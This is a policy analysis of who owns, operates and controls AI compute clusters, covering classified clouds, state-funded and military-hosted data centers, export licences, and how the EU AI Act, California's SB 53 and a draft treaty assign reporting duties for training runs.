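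These contracts are for cloud services, and the Pentagon deals with AI developers separately. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, heavily redacted in many places (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). They included one contract about OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but the government had not yet handed over the equivalent contracts for the other three firms. To work out who is responsible for a classified AI job, an outsider would need at least the cloud order and the developer's contract, and perhaps a third contract with a firm such as Palantir, whose software connects soldiers to the model.

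### Running a finished model

Inference is the best documented of the activities in these clouds that matter to a treaty on training. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. The model could process the agencies' files there but was not trained on them.

In February 2026, iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* reported, citing Reuters, that Anthropic was the only AI company whose tools were available in classified settings, through third parties. This presumably refers to the military's networks, since OpenAI's models were already running on Venado. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. The agreements covered its IL6 and IL7 networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements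 with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified environments for years, and it wasn't clear at the time how much the agreements changed for them (Newsmax, *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*, 2026).

Anthropic was missing from the list because it had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Much of that work may have stayed on the same machines, since Anthropic had supplied its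 models through other firms. If so, the developer behind a classified system changed within months while the owner and the operator stayed the same.

### Fine-tuning on classified data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to improve it at a particular task. Fine-tuning the hypothetical model with 170 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of intelligence reports would take about 10²² FLOP (6 × 170 billion × 10 billion), a thousandth of what the original training took. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 64 H100s could do it in a little over two days. This would fall below a treaty threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP unless the drafters counted the original training as well.

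In early 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to train commercial AI models on classified data, an anonymous defense official told MIT Technology Review. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data center, and the Pentagon would continue to own the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department first wanted to test how well models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It isn't clear who would own the new weights, or whether the company or the department would direct the training and so count as the developer.

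The likely partners were OpenAI and xAI, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The article also reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, that a single model used across the department might reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance. The department could avoid this by training a separate version for each group of users, but it would then have many versions of one company's model, each with its own short training run.

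Neither the Pentagon nor the companies appear to have confirmed that any of this training has begun. Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, "government-tuned", but that could mean they have different instructions and filters rather than new weights. Fortune reported that OpenAI does not train its models on data from the platform's military version of ChatGPT.

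The same ambiguity affects a document obtained by The Intercept, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers often use fine-tuning to change how often a model refuses requests, but they can also do some of this by removing filters. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract but said a few hours later to disregard the confirmation, so outsiders could not establish from it what the two sides had agreed.

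An agency might not need the developer's help, because Nvidia and Reflection make models whose weights anyone can download. Cleared staff could carry a copy into a classified region and fine-tune it without telling either company.

### Training a model from the start

No agency or company has publicly described training a large language model from scratch in a classified region. Amazon does sell tools for this, and it lists SageMaker, its service for training and customising models, among those that agencies will use on the new capacity. Agencies may well have trained smaller models on secret data, for instance to recognise vehicles in drone footage.

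An agency has little reason to train a language model from scratch when it can start with a copy of a commercial one. Most of what a model learns comes from ordinary text, which AI companies have already collected and paid to process. An agency might still train its own if it wanted to know exactly what went into the model, perhaps because it feared that a rival had planted something in the public data. A lack of hardware has probably also kept agencies from doing this, but the 100,000 GPUs that Amazon and Nvidia plan to install would remove that obstacle.

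The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such training has happened. Outsiders don't know how many AI chips are in any of these regions or how agencies divide the chips' time between training and inference. A secret training run wouldn't appear in the available announcements and redacted contracts, and the companies' descriptions of what customers could do are mostly advertising.

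### What the operator can observe

Amazon or Microsoft would know much more than the public. The operator's most useful evidence is the bill, which depends on how many chips a customer used and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. At about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could perform at most 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the operator can rule out a 10²⁵ FLOP training run on them that month. With 10,000 chips, the maximum rises to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 2 × 10²⁵ is realistic. The customer could then have trained a model above the threshold or spent the month running an existing model to answer analysts' questions, and the operator couldn't tell which from the bill.

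Power use helps to distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for days or weeks, and their power use rises and falls together as they alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Power use for inference usually follows demand, so it drops at night and at weekends. However, an agency that runs a finished model over years of satellite images would also keep its chips busy around the clock. Some newer training methods can make training look more like inference, because the model spends much of the run generating answers and then learns from the ones that score well.

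The operator can also measure the traffic between servers, even if encryption hides the content. Training a large model across many servers produces heavy traffic at every step, whereas a finished model can often answer a request on one server or a few. Fine-tuning is easier to miss because one common technique leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the work can fit on a single server and produce almost no traffic between machines.

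How much more the operator learns depends on what the customer buys. A customer that uses a managed service such as SageMaker submits its work to Amazon's software as a training job, so the operator can tell that training is under way. A customer that rents bare servers and installs its own software reveals much less. AWS says it designed its servers so that its staff cannot log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. The operator then can't see whether the weights started as random numbers or as a copy of somebody's model, what the data contained, or what the result is for. It also can't count computing that the same customer did in another company's cloud, so it can't certify the total for a model trained in several places.

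Cleared engineers who see the load on a Top Secret cluster are not allowed to discuss it with uncleared colleagues, possibly including the lawyers who would prepare Amazon's treaty reports. Even if Amazon knew a run's size to within a factor of two, it could still need the agency's permission to disclose it, whatever access inspectors had.

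## What does a state control when it funds or hosts a cluster for private firms?

A government that uses a classified cloud region is a customer with its own work to run. States also fund or host clusters that private firms use mainly for their own purposes. Neither funding nor hosting a cluster automatically lets a state decide what runs on the chips. Its influence comes from the terms of the grant or lease and from its ordinary legal powers. In some countries, a foreign government also has influence because it licensed the export of the chips.

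### India subsidises time on private chips

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national AI program, in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Computing takes the largest share. The government invited private cloud companies to offer GPUs through tenders rather than build a supercomputer itself, and it normally pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. Suppliers such as Yotta, Jio and Tata Communications provide the chips and run them. By late 2025 the scheme covered more than 38,000 GPUs and similar chips, and the government advertised a subsidised price of about ₹65 (75 US cents) an hour.

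The government also chose about a dozen groups to build Indian AI models. The first, a start-up called Sarvam AI, was given 4,096 H100s to use for six months. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time at 8-bit precision, or half that at 16-bit. Either total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, though Sarvam may not have used it all on one model. It released models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights in February 2026.

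The government chooses the developers and pays by the GPU-hour, so it should know roughly how much computing each one uses. It could also withdraw the subsidy, which would probably end a start-up's training run, though a developer with other investors could carry on at the market price. But it doesn't own these chips or schedule the jobs on them. It has announced a separate secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for what it calls sovereign and strategic applications, presumably because it doesn't consider rented time on private chips safe enough for sensitive work.

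A treaty exemption for training that a government paid for would cover Sarvam's models, though both the chips and the developer were private.

### China's computing centers and vouchers

The Chinese state more often owns the cluster as well as funding it. City governments, state laboratories and state-controlled telecom companies have built AI computing centers and let private companies use them. An early example is Cloud Brain II, a cluster of Huawei chips at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen. In 2021, Huawei and the laboratory trained PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion weights, on 2,048 Huawei chips. Later that year, the search company Baidu trained part of a 260-billion-weight model on the laboratory's chips.

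Many cities also give smaller firms computing vouchers, which cover part of the bill when a firm rents time from an approved center. By early 2024 at least 17 cities had promised such vouchers, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour for a chip as fast as an H100, $200,000 buys 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% efficiency. That is a thirtieth of the EU's threshold, so one voucher of this size wouldn't pay for the kind of run that a treaty is likely to cover.

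A state that funds a cluster can set conditions on its hardware. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told new state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. The authorities could impose this rule on private operators that had accepted state money. The rule gave the state control over which chips the operators bought, but not necessarily over which models their customers trained.

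An exemption for "government-owned" clusters would be hard to word in a way that worked in China. For example, the state controls the telecom company China Mobile, but private investors can buy its shares, and it rents computing power to commercial customers. An exemption that included such companies would cover much more commercial training in China than in the United States, where private companies own most of the large clusters. The US government would probably refuse it for that reason.

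Some of the state's strongest powers don't depend on who paid for a cluster. China's National Defense Mobilization Law lets the authorities requisition civilian resources in an emergency. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. Either government might therefore claim priority on a wholly private cluster in its territory, and a treaty based only on funding and ownership would not account for these powers.

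### Stargate UAE

In the Gulf, the company that builds the cluster is often close to the host government, while the operator and the developer are foreign. Stargate UAE is the largest such project. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced it in May 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, that would power about 100,000 GPUs, the number Argonne has proposed for its own center.

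G42 is formally a company, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the sovereign fund Mubadala is a shareholder. The Emirati government can probably learn much about the project through G42, regardless of the contract terms. It also has a host state's ordinary powers, such as the power to inspect or close the site. The partners did not specify in their announcement who would own the chips or whether the government would get priority in using them.

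Suppose OpenAI trains a large model on a cluster in Abu Dhabi. Under a treaty that made each state responsible for its territory, the UAE would have to report the training run, although the people who know the run's size would work for two American companies. If states were responsible for their own companies, the duty would fall on the United States, which can't send inspectors to Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent. If the treaty used both tests, the two governments might report the same run twice, or each might leave it to the other.

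G42 also runs a cluster of AMD chips in Buffalo, New York, that ranked 20th on the TOP500 in November 2025, according to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a policy paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. The United States hosts this cluster, but a company linked to a foreign government operates it.

### US export licences

American companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. BIS can attach conditions that restrict who uses the chips, and for what, even after delivery. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

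The licences are not public, and the fullest account of what such conditions involve is a paper by Alvarez & Marsal, a firm with a stake in them. The firm discloses that it is the Commerce-approved security consultant for a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. It also helped, at another firm, to design the secure environment behind G42's compliance system. The paper proposes making outside consultants a regular part of such deals, which would presumably profit the firm.

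The supercomputer at KAUST is the GPU section of Shaheen III, which ranked 22nd on the TOP500 in June 2026. According to the paper, its export licence required controls on AI models, screening of intended uses, and rules for handling data. KAUST assigned this work to a committee that had reviewed research projects since 2009. G42 developed its own system of controls with the US and Emirati governments, and the paper reports that BIS has cited it as a model for future licences.

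The paper recommends similar controls for any large cluster that runs on licensed American chips:

- The operator checks each user's identity and affiliations, and approves access for one project at a time.
- It treats people who log in from abroad as strictly as people who enter the building.
- It counts the hardware periodically, so that nobody can quietly resell it.
- It restricts the export of trained weights.
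- An independent party monitors compliance continuously and reports to the government that issued the licence.

These are recommendations, and existing licences may require less. If a licence included all of them, the US government would know more about a cluster in Saudi Arabia than it normally knows about one in Texas, even though it would not own, fund or host the Saudi cluster.

Alvarez & Marsal argues that KAUST and G42 show that strict controls don't slow a project down. It also acknowledges that both had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state, years of planning and individually negotiated licences. Two successful projects, described by a firm that worked on both, are weak evidence that the same controls would work at dozens of sites.

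The conditions may also vary between licences, because the United States currently has no general rule. The Trump administration isn't enforcing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, and in March 2026 it withdrew a draft replacement from review.

The US government can also act through the developer. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign. By July it had begun to restore access for vetted users, while the order was before the courts. The paper concludes that a foreign customer is safer with computers and models under its own control. Stargate UAE would offer less of this protection because one of its operators, OpenAI, is an American company that the US government can order to stop.

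A treaty could borrow parts of this system, especially the reports on who used which chips. But the licences serve American policy and put no limits on clusters in the United States, and only the US government receives the reports. China would have no reason to accept the reports as proof that anyone was complying with a treaty.

### Army land for private data centers

The US Army plans to lease land to companies for commercial data centers. A statute, 10 U.S.C. 2667, allows the armed forces to lease out land that they aren't using but want to keep. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), a January notice, offered land at Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Under its terms, a company must finance, build, own and operate the data center for fifty years, then remove it and restore the site. The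 company must pay at least the market rate for the land, in cash or in kind, and cannot count on any Army money.

On March 26, 2026, the U.S. Army announced that it had conditionally selected two companies to build data centers on its bases. Carlyle, an investment firm, would get about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would get about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The selection gave each company only the exclusive right to negotiate a lease. The Army expected the Fort Bliss data center to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway one in 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported that each project would probably cost its investors billions of dollars.

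Fort Bliss could become one of the largest AI sites in the world. An Army official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it would start with about 100 megawatts of computing and need 3 gigawatts by 2029, more than the local utility can generate. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, the first stage could supply 50,000 GPUs and the full site as many as 1.5 million. If each were as fast as a GPU in Lux, the first stage could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days and the full site in about nine hours. These are maximums, and the plans may still shrink. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, had asked the Army to slow down and consider another location. In May, she put the figure under discussion closer to 2.5 gigawatts in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (Escobar, 2026).

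The data center proposed for Dugway would be smaller, at 500 megawatts, according to the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe that opposes the project and fears for its groundwater (KSL, *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*).

### What the Army would receive

An Army spokesperson told Truthout (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*) that the Army would accept "a key portion" of each data center's dedicated capacity as rent instead of cash, and that the developers could sell the excess commercially. The Texas Tribune reports that at Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its business and the military would have a more secure portion. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Army wants its share for AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms.

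The Army hasn't announced how large the share will be. Even a tenth of the first stage at Fort Bliss would be 5,000 GPUs, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days. The usefulness of a share defined in megawatts or GPUs would also differ greatly between the tenth and fortieth years of the lease, unless the company had to replace old chips.

It's also unclear who would own the chips. The January notice requires the company to own the "data center", which might mean only the building and its power and cooling. CyrusOne usually rents space to customers who bring their own servers, and Carlyle, an investor, would presumably look for cloud or AI companies as tenants. If the tenants own all the chips, the landlord has no computing power to give the Army unless it buys chips or persuades a tenant to set some aside. The Army's share could then have one owner and the rest of the site several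 others, as at Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips in some buildings and Microsoft in others.

Even the ownership of the buildings may be unsettled. The notice assigns them to the company, but The Texas Tribune reported in April that local taxes would depend on whether Carlyle or the Army ended up owning them.

### Whether anyone has signed a lease

No signed lease appears in any public account up to the end of November 2026. In April, Army officials said they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. Escobar wrote in May that the two sides had not yet signed a term sheet, an outline of the main terms, and that the environmental review would follow almost immediately after they did. The Army expected to finish the review by the end of the year, and its spokesperson told Truthout that the review must be complete before anyone signs a final lease. In late August, KSL still described Dugway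 as a proposal.

EconoTimes' later report, *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026), published on November 29, says that "no lease agreement had been finalized". That sentence describes the selections in March, so it doesn't show whether a lease had been signed by November. The Army could have signed a preliminary document since March without announcing it. A final lease is unlikely unless the environmental review finished early.

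### What changes on a base

Hosting a cluster on a military base most obviously gives the state control over access. A visitor to a private data center needs permission from the company that runs it, but on a base the armed forces can also refuse entry. An inspector entitled to see a commercial training run might therefore have to wait for the base commander's approval and leave phones and cameras behind. Satellite images could still show the buildings, the cooling equipment and any power plant, so the armed forces couldn't easily hide the size of the site.

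How much this matters depends on where the fence runs. The proposed Fort Bliss site is on the edge of the base, next to homes. Army representatives told Escobar that building farther in might interfere with training and testing. The Army could give the data center its own entrance so that Carlyle's staff wouldn't have to cross the rest of the base. By May it had not completed its assessments of terrorism and other physical threats, so it may not have decided whether to do this.

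The lease could also give the Army rights that it wouldn't have over a data center on private land. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the government may keep ownership, regulatory authority and inspection rights on federal land, and that projects must often follow federal security rules during construction and operation. But a right to inspect the building is separate from a right to read the job records, and the published terms mention no duty to tell the Army what the commercial tenants train.

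A lease under 10 U.S.C. 2667 must let the military revoke it at any time, unless the responsible secretary decides that omitting this right would serve national defense or the public interest. Investors who put billions of dollars into a site will almost certainly ask for that exception. If they get it, the Army would have to rely on the lease's other terms or on emergency powers to take over more of the cluster.

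Even on a military base, the Army's portion would need the kind of security approval that Amazon's classified regions have before it could handle secret data. The Army chose military land partly for physical protection. The commanding general at Fort Bliss told The Texas Tribune that servers needed guarding because data centers had become essential to projecting military power. The commercial halls would also get some of that protection, whatever their tenants used them for.

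### What stays the same

The January notice makes clear that the company still has to obey federal, state and local law. If Congress passed a law to carry out a treaty on AI training, that law could presumably apply to Carlyle and its tenants at Fort Bliss as it would elsewhere in Texas. Restricted access to the base would make the law harder to enforce, but it would still bind the same parties.

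Renting space on a military base doesn't change the developer's role either. An AI company's training run in a rented hall at Fort Bliss would be no more military than the same run at Abilene. But a treaty that exempted "military installations" would exempt that run and most of the site, which could be 3 gigawatts. A company that wanted to avoid inspection would have a good reason to pay more for space on a base. A treaty that instead banned large AI clusters near military facilities would rule out the Army's program.

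### Nine more bases

In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for data centers on nine bases in nine states, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, which were already on the January list. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that these leases would run for 25 years, half as long as the earlier ones, with a possible extension. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027.

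This time the Army is mainly interested in electricity. It prefers a power plant with a data center and will consider a power plant alone, but "proposals for a data center-only will not be considered", according to the notice as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. If the public grid fails, the leased site must have power again within an hour and keep it for at least 14 days. EconoTimes lists security among the company's duties, so private guards may protect these data centers even though they are on Army land.

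The Army might take its rent at these bases as electricity or cash and never use the computers. The Air Force went further in October 2025, when it offered land at five bases for data centers meant for commercial rather than military use, though it may buy services from them (Mesch, 2025, *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*). A cluster on one of those bases might have no government user, in which case it wouldn't count as shared compute, but an exemption for military land would still cover it.

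## Whom do AI laws and draft treaties bind?

The AI laws now in force bind the organisation that trains a model or brings it to market. They apply almost regardless of who owns the cluster or whether it is on military land. The draft treaties focus first on the chips, and would make each state responsible for every large cluster in its jurisdiction, including those it owns.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The chapter binds a model's "provider", and its duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the official text, defines a provider as a person, company, "public authority, agency or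 other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

Owning or running the hardware creates no duty under this chapter. If OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra in Europe, OpenAI is the provider, and Oracle and Crusoe have no duties under it for supplying the chips and the building at Abilene. Tilde, which trained its model on the publicly owned LUMI supercomputer, would likewise be the provider of that model. The Act uses "operator" as a collective name for providers, importers, distributors and others who sell or use AI products. A treaty that borrowed this definition would not cover the people who run the cluster.

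The duties depend more on a model's release than on its training. They begin when a provider first makes the model available on the EU market, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the Commission's guidelines. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point. But a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for "systemic risk", and it could learn this before training ends. The Commission had said its AI Office would clarify what providers must do during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines. A developer that never releases its model in the EU probably has no duties under the Act.

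The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the law presumes, and the Commission can change the threshold. Because the count is cumulative, a developer that trained partly on Lux and partly in a commercial cloud would have to add the two amounts. The operators of Lux and the cloud wouldn't have to report anything, although they hold the records that could confirm the total.

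The count becomes harder to follow when another organisation continues the training. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An agency that fine-tuned the hypothetical 170-billion-weight model on intelligence reports would use about a thousandth of the original compute, so it would not become a provider, even if it released the result.

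Article 2(3) of the Act separately excludes AI systems that people market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. This wording predates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, and is the same in the older text, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion therefore covers a targeting system built by a private contractor as well as one built by an army, but not a translation tool that a defence ministry sells to the public.

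The exclusion covers AI "systems", meaning finished products, and doesn't mention general-purpose models. A developer that sells one model to both the public and the armed forces therefore appears to keep its duties for the model, even though the Act doesn't apply to a purely military product built on it. According to recital 24, an explanatory passage, the Act covers systems marketed for both military and civilian purposes, and military systems later used for civilian work or policing. The armed forces can still use both kinds of system for defence without coming under the Act themselves.

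The Act excludes national security but covers public security, and a post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that the two are hard to distinguish. An interior ministry might use the same model to find spies and to investigate burglaries. On a shared cluster, both jobs could run on the same chips in the same week, and the operator's records would probably not show the difference.

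The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but few government agencies that train models are likely to qualify. To do so, an agency would have to place its model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. An agency that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't do that. The Act could still apply to a system that the agency built on the model and used in the EU, unless the purpose was exclusively military or related to national security. American work on Venado or in Amazon's Top Secret regions would fall outside the Act for several reasons.

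The EU excluded military AI from its AI Act but intended it to remain subject to other law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* describes public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for it. A treaty that copied the Act's exclusion would leave the same gap in international law.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", which it defines as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state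 summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 applies earlier than most of the EU's rules, because an organisation can become a frontier developer when it starts a run. Chip ownership is again irrelevant, so OpenAI, rather than Oracle, would be the frontier developer for a run of this size at Abilene. A company training on Lux would rarely reach the threshold.

A government agency that trained a frontier model would probably not be covered. A state generally cannot regulate the federal government without its consent, and California's courts are reluctant to read general words such as "person" to include public agencies if that would limit the agencies' powers. UT-Battelle is harder to classify because it is a private contractor. It might count as a person if it directed the training of a model itself, but it would probably claim some of the federal government's immunity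 for work that DOE ordered.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon hired a company to train a large model on secret data and forbade it to disclose incidents, the company could argue that the contract overrides its duty to report them to California. The state might then never learn of the training run, even though the law covers the company.

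SB 53 also calls for officials to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to widen access for researchers and others. If California builds it and lets companies train frontier models there, the law would still bind those developers, but not CalCompute as the cluster's operator.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit training compute. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's member states, have ratified it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

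Article 3 requires each state to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". For other private actors, the state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking other suitable measures. On a machine like Lux, the stricter rule would cover a Genesis Mission project that UT-Battelle carried out for DOE. The looser rule would cover a company that bought hours for its own product, even though both jobs ran on the same servers.

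This distinction also suits classified clouds better than a list of government bodies would. Amazon acts on an agency's behalf when it builds an AI system for that agency, so the government could not escape the strict rule by hiring a company. It is less clear whether Amazon acts on the agency's behalf when it only rents out chips.

However, the convention excludes most of the cases that would worry a rival state. No state has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law. It does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A government could therefore train a large model for any purpose without the convention applying to most of the training.

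### American rules for clusters and cloud firms

The United States briefly had a rule that applied to hardware. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models. Organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster would also have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

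Until the department chose other definitions, the order set the threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations.

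The Abilene cluster is about twenty times as fast as this threshold, the proposed center at Argonne would be about five times as fast, and Lux runs at a fifth of the threshold speed. Oracle would have had to report Abilene because it owns the chips, and "possess" might have covered other firms there too. The order relied on the president's powers over industry under the Defense Production Act, so private investors who owned the Argonne chips would probably have had to report them, but DOE would not have had to if it owned them.

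The duty to report computing clusters under Executive Order 14110 applied regardless of what ran on them. A private cluster running only classified work would have counted unless the Commerce Department made an exception. The reports went only to the US government, so they would have given other states no assurance. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

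The Commerce Department proposed a separate rule for cloud companies in January 2024. It would have required American firms that rent out computing power, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These duties would have fallen on the seller of computing time, which usually operates the cluster and often owns it.

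Under this rule, Oracle would have had to verify G42's identity if the Emirati company rented Oracle's chips, but would not have had to report runs by OpenAI or an American agency. The department had not adopted the rule when Trump took office and doesn't appear to have adopted it since. The requirement to identify customers rests on an older order from January 2021, so revoking Biden's order removed only part of the rule's legal basis.

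### A draft treaty that starts from the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that each state agree not to carry out training runs above certain limits, and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The state would have to obey the limits in its own laboratories and enforce them on companies. The draft has no general exemption for defence ministries.

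The limits are far below the thresholds in today's laws:

- States would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For a model that already existed when the agreement took effect, they would prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs above 10²² FLOP but below these limits would need approval in advance.
- Smaller runs would need no approval.

The prohibition would therefore start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that would need further study. They would let a technical body change the numbers or authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

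On Lux, a job would need approval after about 175 node-hours at 8-bit precision, or less than half an hour on the full machine. The smallest block of time OLCF sells would provide ten times the prohibited amount of computation. A company could still buy the hours for inference or physical simulations, but OLCF would have to know which it was running.

The draft controls hardware as well as training. States would have to place every "covered chip cluster", defined as one with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, in a facility declared to the technical body. A single Lux server is about as fast as 20 H100s, so it would count by itself. States would have 120 days to register their clusters, and would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

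None of this would require a government to own the chips. Scher and colleagues explain that large data centers could stay where they are, "under private ownership", if the parties could monitor them. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Oracle could therefore keep its chips at Abilene, but could not move them without permission or rent them out for a prohibited run.

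The draft lists possible methods of checking how chips are used. One is for a cluster's operator to declare its workloads, and inspectors could test these declarations by rerunning some of the jobs. If the technical body could not get enough assurance by any method, the AI hardware would have to stay switched off. The draft places the legal duty on the state, so the United States would have to pass a law to make Oracle or OLCF file these declarations. Congress did something similar in 1998, when it applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

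The draft keeps its limits on clusters that matter to national security but changes how compliance is checked. Foreign inspectors might have less physical access to a sensitive facility and rely more on automated monitoring. Amazon would find this easier to accept for its classified regions than other states would find a total exemption.

But another part of the draft would restrict secret work much more. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The technical body would also get supervised access to the training code and data. Fine-tuning a 170-billion-weight model on intelligence reports takes just over 10²² FLOP, so the United States would have to admit a Chinese inspector to a Top Secret region before the work could start. Scher and colleagues include safeguards against copying classified data and allow review through secure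 channels, but the United States would almost certainly still refuse to admit the inspector. An agency could stay under the limit by using less data.

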